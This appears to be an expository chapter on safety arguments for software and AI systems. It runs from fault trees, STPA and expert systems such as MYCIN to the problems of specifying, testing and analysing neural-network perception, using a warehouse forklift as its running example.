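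Under Principle 3, the software must satisfy its requirements, and engineers must verify that it does. Hawkins and colleagues partly attribute the 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander to inadequate testing, which did not properly cover brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

Principle 4 requires engineers to find and deal with hazardous behaviour that the design introduces. For example, in 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its crew false warnings, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. An accelerometer had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. But restarting the unit erased the record of the fault, so when the backup also failed, the software went back to using the first accelerometer.

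The "+1" is that confidence in each of the four must be in proportion to the software's contribution to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a separate hard-wired system can protect the reactor if the computerised one fails, so the software needs less evidence than it would alone. The Boeing 777's primary flight computer has no such backup, and its makers supplied mathematical proofs as well as tests.

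The standards cover these principles unevenly. All of them require traceability, but Hawkins and colleagues find them weaker on recording whether the intent of the requirements has survived, which was the failure in the Warsaw case. They find the least discussion of searching the software design for new hazards, which might have caught the accelerometer problem. A team can therefore comply with a standard and still allow either kind of failure.

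### The argument in five premises

With the hardware and software analyses combined, the case for version A rests on five premises:

1. Engineers can specify the hazards and the safe behaviour in advance.
2. They can trace every route to a hazard to identifiable parts, conditions or interactions.
3. They have blocked each route or made it rare enough, and checks show this.
4. The protective measures do not share a cause of failure.
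5. If a failure still occurs, engineers can explain it and remove its cause.

The forklift behaves safely if it stops for any object within the set distance, which an inspector can test with a cylinder. The possible causes of failure are the three cut sets and any mistakes in the program. The checks include failure records for the hardware, and reviews and tests for the software. The fourth premise is that the brake channels fail independently, and a third of the calculated risk depends on it.

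With the fifth premise, the argument can tolerate some failures of the other four, which nobody expects to hold perfectly. When the Boeing 777 malfunctioned, investigators could trace the problem to a particular design decision, which programmers could change. An unforeseen failure like this reduces confidence in the original analysis, but it also leads to a repair that permanently removes one route to failure. Replacing the scanner with a camera and neural network would make all five premises harder to support.

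### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of this approach, mainly disputes the second premise. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe conventional analysis as a search for chains of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments hit somebody. Engineers can break the chain with a coating, thicker metal or a screen. They accept that this method worked well for older electromechanical systems, but argue that in systems full of software, parts can interact dangerously when none of them has failed.

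In one example, rental cars brought a ferry service in Washington state to a standstill. The rental company had fitted them with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars could not drive away at the other end. The device and the ferry both worked as designed, and a separate FMEA of each might have found nothing wrong.

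Chains of events can also draw attention away from organisations. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's criticism to a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the road and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the truck's white side against a bright sky. US investigators found that the system was not designed to recognise crossing trucks, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A chain that begins with the failure to notice the truck leaves out the decision to sell the system in that form.

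Leveson's alternative treats safety as a control problem. Engineers set constraints on how the system may behave, then look for ways the people and machines in control could break them. Her method for this, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then invert each hazard to get a constraint. For the forklift, the hazard is that it moves towards a person without braking, and the constraint is that it must brake in time. Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. The controller commands the brakes and receives readings from the scanner. A warehouse manager above the controller sets the speed limit and receives reports on deliveries and accidents.

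In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe because:

- it is missing, as when the controller does not brake for a person;
- its presence is dangerous, as when hard braking throws an unstable load onto a worker nearby;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long, as when the controller releases the brakes while the person is still in the way.

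The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about, and how a safe command could fail to take effect. In one such loss scenario, the manager raises the speed limit by 20 percent to meet a delivery target. At the same braking force, the truck now needs 44 percent more distance to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If nobody enlarges the scanner's detection zone, the truck can hit someone even though the scanner, controller and brakes all work as specified, and none of the three cut sets covers this accident.

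An analyst could include a manager's change to the speed limit in the fault tree, because Stamatelatos and colleagues allow human and software errors as basic events. But the analyst would have to think of it first, and STPA makes that more likely by including the manager in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more. However, Leveson invented STPA, and a longer list doesn't show how many of the extra scenarios matter. The added event would also need a probability, and nobody has a dependable failure rate for such decisions.

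STPA still explains safety in terms of causality, although Dobbe presents constraints as a replacement for such explanations. Leveson and Thomas define a loss scenario by the "causal factors" that can lead to unsafe commands and hazards, and they treat chains of failures as a subset of their own accident model. Thomas's (2024) analysis of the Mars Polar Lander in *STPA Introduction* also reads as a sequence of causes, in which the legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors produced a touchdown signal, the software registered a landing and shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed.

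The constraints are causal as well. Saying that Tesla should have kept drivers from disengaging for long periods implies that doing so would probably have prevented the crash, or others like it. Engineers who accept Leveson's criticism still have to trace causes, but they have more to look for, including decisions by managers and interactions between parts that have not failed.

Analysts using STPA can still miss causes. Leveson and Thomas say their four kinds of unsafe command are provably complete, but that guarantee does not cover the reasons a command might go wrong. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly because new practitioners get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. The second premise therefore depends on the analysts' knowledge and imagination, whichever method they use.

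### Whether a good process shows a low failure rate

Another criticism concerns the third premise and applies to ordinary software. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, note that engineers typically specify a whole system's safety integrity in numbers, such as failure rates. For software, however, *Software Safety Arguments* points out that most standards list activities for each integrity level. A team that completes every activity has records of reviews and tests, but can't tell from them how often the program will fail.

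For the forklift, this gap could matter. If a mistake in the controller's program kept the truck from stopping on one demand in three million, the total would rise from 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1.08 × 10⁻⁶, above the target. With 1,000 demands a day, the fleet would run for more than eight years on average before the mistake first kept a truck from stopping.

*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reports the views of a study group on nuclear safety in Britain. The group concluded that meeting the standards of the time was not enough to show that a system was fit for its purpose. It advised engineers to assume that even surprisingly small programs contain design faults, and it called the software reliability that anyone could demonstrate "quite modest". One reason is that software behaves discontinuously. A program that handles the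 input 10 correctly may fail on 9, whereas a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine.

Littlewood and colleagues also rejected the idea that two different programs could make up for this. They called claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" if the claims assumed that the two programs fail independently. They did think that using different programs might bring some benefit.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviews and analysis give engineers grounds for confidence that the program has no dangerous faults at all, rather than a measurement of its failure rate. That confidence makes a modest amount of testing more informative. If engineers have no prior knowledge of a system, *n* hours without failure give it only about an even chance of running for another *n*. If they are already 95 percent confident that it has no dangerous faults, the same *n* hours make it likely to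 run for another 10*n*.

Engineers also do not need to establish the lifetime failure rate before a system enters service. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, all copies of a new system may need to run for a combined 100,000 hours in the first year. Given the prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would support operating the system for that long, and ten copies could complete the tests in about six weeks. Experience from the first year then supports operation in the second, when more copies are in use. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the safety record of commercial aircraft as evidence that the approach works.

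The calculation depends on the 95 percent figure being right. If that figure is based only on a completed checklist, the original objection still applies. *Software Safety Arguments* therefore proposes an argument from evidence that is largely independent of how the team developed the software. For version A, reviewers could show directly that every reading inside the stopping distance leads to a braking command, and for a small program they might prove it mathematically. Such a proof would rule out the mistake that appears once in eight years, which testing would probably miss. The engineers would still need the fault tree and the hazard analysis to check that the scanner's readings and the chosen stopping distance are right.

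## What expert systems could explain, and what they could not

Before neural networks became dominant, many AI programs for medicine and industry were expert systems, which draw conclusions by applying written if-then rules to facts. An expert system can display the rules behind each conclusion, so it seems to offer the explanation that engineers find lacking in a learned model. How useful that explanation is to a safety engineer depends on what the rules contain.

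### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. It worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it found every rule with a conclusion about its identity and checked the rule's conditions. Each unknown condition became a new goal, which the program tried to settle by applying other rules or prompting the doctor for information. It recorded every goal, the rules it had tried and whether each rule had succeeded.

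The doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed an answer, or HOW to see what had established a fact. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce part of a consultation in which MYCIN wants to know whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program displays Rule 037. In plain words, the rule is that if an organism

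- is gram-negative, which is the result of a standard staining test,
- is rod-shaped,
- can grow with or without oxygen, and
- did not infect the patient in hospital,

then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

The program lists the first three conditions as already established, so the doctor can see that only the fourth is open. A second WHY shows that the program needs the family to identify the exact organism with Rule 003. The doctor then asks where the condition about oxygen came from by typing HOW. Rule 027 had given 0.8 for growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 for growth only without it. For the staining result, the program points to the doctor's answer to question 11.

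MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. Rule 009 identifies a spherical, gram-negative organism as *Neisseria*. The organism in this consultation was a rod, so the rule did not apply, and the program could display the condition that was not met.

### From a wrong answer to a rule

If a laboratory later finds that MYCIN identified the wrong family, an engineer can follow the trace back to the error. Somebody may have misread the stain and entered a false fact. Rule 027 may have led to the wrong conclusion about oxygen even though the facts were right, or the system may have had no rule for this kind of organism. The engineer can correct the fact, edit the rule or add a new one, then run the case again to check the answer. This fits the fifth premise of the conventional safety argument, that engineers can explain a failure and remove its cause.

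Written rules also let engineers find some dangerous behaviour before it happens. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a report for NASA, gives the example of a toy expert system that packs groceries into bags that may break at 30 pounds. One rule allows six large items of at most 4 pounds each in a bag, and another allows twelve medium items of at most 2 pounds each, so each rule on its own allows at most 24 pounds. A third rule adds small items to any bag that isn't full, and a bag counts as full at 24 small items. But small items can also weigh 2 pounds each, so the fifteenth can bring the bag to 30 pounds. Testing every possible order of up to 100 items would take about 8 × 10⁷⁷ tests, but a short calculation for each rule reveals the problem.

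Fixing a rule could have effects beyond those a trace showed. Rushby reports that programmers found rule bases hazardous to maintain, mainly because they had trouble predicting how a change would affect the other rules. An edit to Rule 027 could change the diagnosis of every patient for whom the program used it. Developers could see exactly what they had edited but not everything the edit had affected, so Rushby wanted them to rerun earlier cases after each change.

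### What MYCIN's rules left out

A rule trace is a chain of inferences, which may not be a chain of causes. Rule 009 identifies an organism from its stain and shape, but the stain does not cause the organism's identity. The trace is a causal explanation in the sense that it shows which computation produced the output, but it does not show whether the rule is right about patients.

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) describes an attempt to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students. The tutor could recite the rules but not justify them. For example, one rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug is deposited in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. The rule contained only the age and the drug, not this reason.

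Clancey sorted MYCIN's rules by what justified them:

| Justification | Example |
|---|---|
| Properties of a class | A gram-negative rod that cannot grow in oxygen may be *Bacteroides* |
| Cause and effect | A meningitis patient on steroids may have an infection with *E. coli* |
| Common knowledge | A male patient is not pregnant |
| Definition | A patient who took a poorly absorbed drug by mouth did not get an adequate dose |

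Only the second kind of rule relies on a process in the patient's body. Doctors understood the mechanism behind some of these rules well. For others, they knew which event caused which but not under what conditions, or they knew only that two things tended to occur together. MYCIN stored all of these rules in the same if-then form, so a doctor reading a trace could not tell which rules rested on a well-understood mechanism and which on an unexplained association.

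Steroids weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. The steroid rule left out these steps and linked steroids directly to three likely organisms: *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas* (0.1). The numbers are certainty factors, which express how strongly the experts believed a conclusion. Clancey found that in causal rules they generally mixed judgments of probability with those of cost and benefit, so an engineer could not treat them as failure rates.

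The experts may have left out their reasons because they could not readily state them. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or answered tentatively after a long pause. The intermediate steps are usually the same for every patient, so an experienced doctor has little need to think about them.

Other parts of the rules had no medical meaning. One rule checked that a patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism, which kept the program from asking about alcoholism in children. MYCIN also tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so a doctor who wondered why it had considered one organism before another might find that the only reason was the rule numbers.

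The missing reasons matter most in unusual cases. A doctor who knows why the tetracycline rule exists can break it when the infection might kill the child, since discoloured teeth are then the lesser harm. Clancey also describes a San Francisco Bay Area outbreak of a fungal meningitis that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley. MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed these cases, but doctors could, because they knew how the organism reached people and could see that freak winds had carried it to patients who had not been to the valley.

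The link between travel and disease held for years and then failed, much as the link between vests and people fails when visitors arrive without vests. Writing an association down as a rule makes it easier to find but not more dependable. For example, the pneumonia project's rule that asthma lowers the risk of death was easy to read but not dependable.

Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, came to doubt that developers could have solved the problem by attaching a reason to every rule. He had originally thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He later preferred to call it a design rationale, because people can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. A written reason gives reviewers something to examine, but they still have to judge whether it is sound.

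### Programs with a model of causes

Some developers built the causes into the program. CASNET, developed at Rutgers University, advised on glaucoma, a group of eye diseases that damage the optic nerve. *Representation of Expert Knowledge for Consultation* (Kulikowski and Weiss, 1982) describes the "causal-associational network" that gives CASNET its name as a model of disease processes. The network links states of the disease from cause to effect. For example, raised pressure in the eye can damage the optic nerve, and the damage can cause loss of vision. A test result counts as evidence for one of these states instead of leading directly to a diagnosis.

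Weiss's *A Model-Based Consultation System for the Long-Term Management of Glaucoma* describes a model that covered the course of both treated and untreated disease, which a doctor needs to know when choosing a treatment. A causal link is also easier to challenge than an association, because researchers can test whether lowering eye pressure protects the optic nerve.

CASNET still depended on what specialists believed. Weiss reports that the program included alternative expert opinions on disputed subjects, so its developers could not settle every link. The program also did little more with its causal model than add up evidence. *Causal Understanding of Patient Illness in Medical Diagnosis* notes that CASNET "simply propagates weights", whereas a later program, ABEL, worked with causal descriptions at several levels of detail.

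Causal models are easier to build for machines, because a machine's designers presumably know how it works. Rushby describes two expert systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's electrical power supply. Developers wrote the first system's 110 rules by hand. A checking program found seven problems in those rules, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated faults. A computer generated the second system's 75 rules from a model of how the power supply works. The checking program found no problems in them, the system correctly diagnosed all 14 faults, and the work took half as long.

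Fourteen simulated faults are too few to establish a low failure rate, and the model could contain the same mistakes as the simulator. But the second system has an advantage whatever its score, because engineers can review its model of the power supply, which is easier to understand than the rules derived from it. If the model has a wire in the wrong place, they can correct it and regenerate the rules.

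### Sensible rules that conflict

Every rule in a rule base can look reasonable on its own and the whole set can still give contradictory orders. Suppose a warehouse gives a forklift these three rules:

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person is ahead | Stop |
| 2 | The fire alarm is sounding | Clear the aisle |
| 3 | The truck has to clear the aisle | Keep moving |

Rule 1 protects people in the truck's path, and the other two keep trucks from blocking an escape route. If the alarm sounds while somebody is ahead, the truck has to both stop and keep moving. Removing any one of the three rules removes the contradiction, so a reviewer who compares them two at a time may miss it. Several checking programs of the 1980s had the same weakness, because they looked for pairs of rules with the same conditions and opposite conclusions, and these three rules contain no such pair.

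A better check traces each conclusion back to the facts that can produce it. The truck stops if a person is ahead, and it keeps moving if the alarm is sounding. Since the two conclusions are incompatible, the engineers have to show that these facts can never occur together:

(person ahead) AND (alarm sounding) must be impossible.

The alarm can sound while somebody is ahead, so the rules are inconsistent. Rushby uses a similar example with five rules to explain this method, which comes from the researchers Kirstie Bellman and Donald Walter. He also warns that ordinary logic can hide the problem. A logician could call the three rules consistent because all of them can be true as long as the alarm never sounds while somebody is ahead, but a warehouse can't rely on that.

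The truck's action would depend on how the program chooses between competing rules. Rushby notes that this choice can change with small differences in the input, or even with irrelevant material elsewhere in the rule base. Engineers could remove the conflict by limiting Rule 3 to cases where nobody is ahead. They cannot learn from the check that this fix is better than weakening Rule 1, because the check includes no information about which mistake would hurt people.

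The same rules are also incomplete. When nobody is ahead and no alarm is sounding, no rule tells the truck whether to stop or move. Engineers would quickly notice this gap, but others are harder to see. In one rule base that Rushby discusses, the rules covered values below 6 and above 6, but under one condition no rule covered exactly 6. An automatic theorem prover failed to prove that the rules covered every case. When Rushby changed "less than 6" to "6 or less", the prover completed the proof in a couple of seconds.

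Supporters of rule checkers pointed out that the tools found many real problems. Rushby argued that if such crude tools could find so many, deeper problems probably remained. He also complained that none of the existing tests came with a formal definition of consistency or completeness. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) then developed a formal definition of consistency for expert systems.

Even a consistent and complete rule base can be wrong. If Rule 1 counts a person as "ahead" only within two metres and the truck needs three metres to stop, no logical check of the rules will reveal the error. In *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, Harper makes the general point that formal methods find errors in how people describe a system, but cannot show that the described behaviour suits the system's surroundings.

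### The safety debate

By the late 1980s, expert systems had begun to move from laboratories into use, and people argued publicly about whether they were safe. *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990) mentions a British television programme on the technology's dangers, and cites the Boden report, *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1989), for calls to restrict unsupervised systems in safety-critical work. A group chaired by Margaret Boden produced the report for Britain's Council for Science and Society.

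Fox worried about catastrophic errors, and even more about catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish. He wanted people to be able to find the reasons for any error, and a skilled supervisor to be able to override the system where practical. Investigators should be able to examine the data, the conclusions, the assumptions, the goal of the decision and the justification for the program's strategy. A MYCIN trace would have given them the data and the conclusions, but it could not have justified the strategy, which Clancey found was implicit in the order of the rules and of the conditions within them.

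Rushby's main concern was that developers often had no clear statement of what their systems should do. Users may then miss an error, because almost any answer looks reasonable until an autopsy or an engine teardown shows that it was wrong. This undermines the first premise of the conventional argument, that engineers can specify safe behaviour in advance.

His remedy was to specify separately how well a system should perform and how badly it may perform. One expert system planned how to load equipment onto military transport aircraft. The best plan was hard to define, but engineers could require that the aircraft stay balanced while the crew unloaded it in flight. A separate program could check every plan against this requirement, regardless of which rules had produced the plan.

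Rushby also recommended that developers of critical applications abandon rule-based expert systems that had no causal model behind the rules. One objection is that human experts often have no explicit model either, and people still trust them. Rushby replied that human experts also have common sense and self-awareness, and that people tolerate mistakes from experts that they would not accept from a machine in a serious role. The fungal meningitis outbreak supports his point about common sense, since doctors could adapt to an outbreak that MYCIN's rules did not cover.

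Practice fell well short of these proposals. *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation* (French, Culbert and Hamilton) reports a survey of expert-system projects at NASA, other government agencies and companies. Fewer than half had any documented requirements, and more than 60 percent had trouble working out how much of the system their tests covered. The systems in use were generally less accurate than people had expected, though the survey could not show whether the systems were poor or the expectations too high. Many developers were experts in the subject but had little programming experience. Poor practice may therefore explain some of the problems people blamed on the technology.

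### What learned models changed

By 1997, researchers were considering neural networks for safety-related work. Robertson (1997), in *Guest Editorial*, introduced a journal issue on the subject and observed that the precise understanding safety engineers want is sometimes impractical when hazards are unpredictable. Neural networks offered a new way to handle such situations, but they would need a different, statistical kind of safety argument. Robertson says that Sharkey and Sharkey, in the same issue, discuss what these arguments might look like, and in particular how to estimate how well a network would perform on inputs outside its training data.

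Suppose an expert system identified people by their reflective vests. A reviewer could find the rule "if an object wears a reflective vest, it is a person", delete it and rerun the old cases. A neural network can rely on the same cue without anyone having written a rule for it, so the safety argument shifts from which rule failed to how often the system fails.

But without the vest rule, the expert system would need another way to recognise people. Somebody would have to write rules for every posture, every type of clothing and every way a body can be partly hidden. Rushby cites psychological evidence that people often cannot report accurately how they reach their judgments, and most people recognise a person in a picture without knowing how they do it. For such tasks, there may be no readable alternative to a neural network, or only a rule base that works badly.

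With the move to learned models, engineers therefore lost the ability to inspect a single rule, repair it and know exactly what they had changed. Rule traces had never assured them that a program's knowledge fitted the world. MYCIN could display its rules just as readily for recommendations that experts rejected, so its developers had to test it. In an evaluation that Rushby describes, a panel of experts judged MYCIN's recommendations mixed in with those of nine people, ranging from students to faculty members. The experts rated MYCIN correct in 65 percent of cases, and none of the nine people scored above 62.5 percent.

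## Why the conventional argument does not carry over to learned models

Engineers can argue that version A of the forklift is safe because they can specify what it should do, trace the routes to a hazard and check that they have blocked each one. These steps are all harder for version B, which uses a camera and a neural network to stop only for people.

### Data in place of a specification

No test piece can stand for "any person" the way a cylinder can stand for "any object" in a test of version A, because people kneel, climb ladders and carry boxes that hide their faces. The designers of version B never write a definition of a person that covers all these cases. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, points out that engineers then have no explicit specification of correctness apart from the training data. The National Academies committee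 adds that it is unclear how to specify even that an image contains a car. A computer receives a picture as millions of brightness values, and nobody knows a formula over those values that is true exactly when a car is present.

Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for situations where the normal conditions for a complete specification are absent. Slides from Fraunhofer IKS (2022) define the gap as the discrepancy between the intended and the specified functionality. They list three causes: a complex and unpredictable operating domain, a complex and unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. The third is easy to overlook because people can act on incomplete instructions. A warehouse manager can simply tell a driver to watch out for people, because the driver will understand that a pair of legs under a shelf belongs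 to a person. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London, a goal that people can pursue without a full definition because they fill in the details on the way. Developers of an autonomous system have to settle those details in advance or leave them to the training data.

Conventional specifications have gaps too. The designers of the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw specified the wrong conditions for deploying its spoilers. But the conditions were in writing, so a reviewer could have read "12 tons on each main landing gear" and asked what would happen if the aircraft touched down leaning to one side. If a collection of 100,000 warehouse pictures includes nobody on a ladder, a reviewer has no sentence to question and has to think of ladders and then search for them.

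### Safety contracts

Burton recommends that engineers stop trying to specify the correct output for every input and instead write a contract. The contract lists assumptions about the surroundings and guarantees that the system must fulfil whenever the assumptions hold:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A(i) means that input i satisfies the assumptions, M(i) is the system's output for that input, and G means that the output satisfies the guarantees. The arrow means "implies".

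For the forklift, suppose each input is a one-second sequence of ten pictures. The assumptions might be that the lights are on, the truck is travelling at no more than 2 metres a second, and a person is standing in the aisle with at least half of their body visible from 4 metres away. If the truck needs 2 metres to stop, it can travel 2 metres before it must brake, which takes one second at the maximum speed. The guarantee can therefore allow up to nine misses in a row, because the tenth picture comes when the truck is 2.2 metres from the person. That leaves 20 centimetres to spare if the computer responds immediately.

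This contract is much easier to test than "detect people". It allows for single errors and connects the network's task to the truck's brakes. Contracts can also include guarantees about robustness and confidence. For example, a small change in lighting must not change the network's answer, and about 80 percent of the people it reports with a confidence of 0.8 should be real detections.

The contract's assumptions still use the word "person", though, without defining it. The contract also guarantees nothing about somebody who steps out from behind a rack 3 metres ahead. Burton acknowledges that engineers need a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid during operation, but does not develop one. Burton expects that in many applications no convincing argument will be possible unless engineers narrow the task, for instance by reducing the range of situations the system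 must handle.

Engineers also cannot prove the contract for every possible input, so they have to infer from evidence that it holds often enough, and someone must decide how often that is. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that a German research project on driverless trains considers a 1 percent probability of failure on demand appropriate. The forklift's target of one failure per million demands is 10,000 times stricter. One argument for a lenient target is that trains take so long to stop that even human drivers often cannot avoid a collision. The paper cites research finding that drivers can avoid only 30 percent of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

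Thomas and Conrad also describe a way to make the specification more detailed. Engineers divide the operating domain into many small domains, each with its own requirement, and check that the training data represent each one and that the network performs well in it. With five postures, four distances, three levels of light and three degrees of cover, the warehouse would have 180 small domains. A reviewer could easily see that none of them covers ladders, or that one has only two pictures. But distinguishing six types of clothing as well would raise the number to 1,080, and each small domain would still need enough pictures. The method reduces the gap but does not close it, because engineers have to know which conditions matter before they can divide the domain by them.

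### From broken parts to insufficiencies

Engineers can list all 50 million weights of a network in a failure modes and effects analysis, but nobody can say what it would mean for any one of them to be wrong, because each weight contributes to the answers for a huge range of pictures and has no separate function. Thomas and Conrad call this the traceability issue, because engineers cannot practically trace the value of a weight back to a requirement as they can a line of code. ISO/IEC's report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists the "non-separability of particular system behaviour" among the problems of verification.

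Part of the conventional analysis still applies. The computer that runs the network can overheat, and the program that performs the multiplications can contain a mistake. Existing standards cover such faults, but they do not help when the computer and the program work correctly and the network still fails to detect a person.

According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), two road-vehicle standards cover different problems. ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and systematic faults, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which matter most for systems with complex sensors such as cameras. A functional insufficiency is a limitation of a specification or model that can cause harm even when no part is broken. It causes an error only when a certain circumstance, called a triggering condition, occurs in operation.

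Burton fits these ideas into the older chain of fault, error and failure. Gaps in the training data, or limits of the network's design, leave the model with an insufficiency. A triggering condition then produces a wrong output. If a later step catches the wrong output, for instance by comparing it with the previous picture, nothing dangerous follows. Otherwise the system may act unsafely. Engineers can use this chain to analyse a network much as they would analyse a machine, with insufficiencies in place of broken parts. For version B, the analysis might begin like this:

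| Insufficiency | Likely cause | Triggering condition | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses crouching people | Few of them in the training pictures | Somebody picks goods from a low shelf | Add pictures of crouching people |
| Finds people by their vests | Nearly everyone in the pictures wears one | A visitor has no vest | Add pictures of people without vests |
| Loses people in glare | The camera overexposes bright scenes | Low sun shines through a loading door | Fit a blind or a second sensor |

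Each row gives a causal explanation that engineers can act on, even though none refers to the network's weights. These explanations are the best reply to the complaint that nobody can analyse a neural network for safety.

However, the rows come from a different source than those in a conventional analysis. Engineers know that a relay can stick open or closed because they know how a relay works, but they know that the network misses crouching people because somebody saw it happen or thought to try it. Burton notes that the lack of explanations for a model's results can limit the causal analysis itself. Thomas and Conrad suggest using explanation methods to find which elements of a network contribute to each small domain. This would partly restore traceability, but they present it as a concept, not established practice.

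Triggering conditions can also combine. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the fatal 2016 Tesla crash as a very rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. If engineers identify 20 relevant factors and divide each into five levels, there are about 3 million ways to choose four factors and a level for each. Carmakers reduce the problem by collecting driving scenarios from many real and simulated vehicles. Rueß and Burton object that this takes a lot of resources and that it is unclear when they have collected enough scenarios.

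### Why code coverage says little

Code coverage, the share of statements or branches that tests have executed, is useful because conventional programs handle different situations in different branches. For example, the code for braking with a heavy load runs only when the load is heavy. If no test has executed that code, it may do something that no requirement specifies.

The code that runs a typical neural network has hardly any branches. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results, replaces negative sums with zero and repeats this for the next layer. The computer runs the same lines for a picture of an empty aisle as for a picture of a child. Thomas and Conrad point out that a single randomly chosen input can therefore achieve high code coverage. A team could report nearly complete coverage after testing one picture and know almost nothing about whether version B stops for people.

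Researchers have looked for substitutes that measure activity inside the network instead of lines of code, but Thomas and Conrad report that none is generally accepted. Engineers can still check that their tests cover each small domain. This replaces requirements coverage but not structural coverage, whose main benefit is revealing when a program can do something the requirements don't call for.

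Testers of conventional software also use one input to represent a group when they expect the program to handle the whole group the same way, and they can often confirm this by reading the code. For a network, a correct answer on one picture is weaker evidence about similar pictures, because a tiny change to the pixels can make the answer wrong. Researchers can search for such changes, and the National Academies committee reports that networks have not reached much more than 70 percent accuracy on RobustBench, a standard benchmark for these attacks. This figure is weak evidence of how often version B would fail, because nobody in a warehouse is likely to alter a camera's pixels on purpose.

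More realistic changes can also cause failures. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a program by Wang and colleagues that alters how one or more nearby vehicles move in a recorded traffic scene to make a self-driving system perform badly. The altered scenes increased collisions within five seconds by 376 percent. After developers retrained the system on such scenes, it still collided in 17.7 percent of cases. These scenes are much harder than normal driving because the program searched for them, but they involve ordinary vehicle movements rather than invisible changes to pixels.

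### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two networks that get the same score on the same test may still behave differently on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The data then do not determine which of those models the developers get.

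To measure the effect, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the same pictures with the same program. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices during training, such as the starting weights. The researchers also tested 30 copies of a larger model, BiT. These shared the same first stage of training, on about 300 million images, and differed only in random choices during the final stage.

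The researchers then tested all the models on pictures unlike those in the ordinary test. Some were test pictures that a program had degraded as severely as the benchmark allows. Others came from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy of each group of models, followed in brackets by the standard deviation, which measures how much the copies differed.

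| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Picking the copy that was most accurate on ordinary images would not have helped much, because accuracy on those was only weakly related to accuracy on degraded images. Accuracy on one kind of degradation was also only weakly related to accuracy on another, so a copy that did well on pixelated images might do poorly on blurred ones.

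Two networks with similar accuracy can also disagree about individual pictures. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16 percent of the ordinary test pictures on average, and on 51 percent of the ObjectNet pictures. On a forklift, two networks with the same score could miss different people.

The differences between copies are much smaller than the overall drop in accuracy. All the ResNet-50 copies did badly on pixelated pictures, and their ObjectNet scores were within about a percentage point of each other. Underspecification therefore explains little of the drop, but it matters for a safety argument because evidence about one model may not apply to its replacement. Unlike two relays of the same type, two networks from the same training process may have different failure modes. If the warehouse retrains version B with the same program and gets the same held-out score, it still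 has to repeat the tests in glare, dust and poor light.

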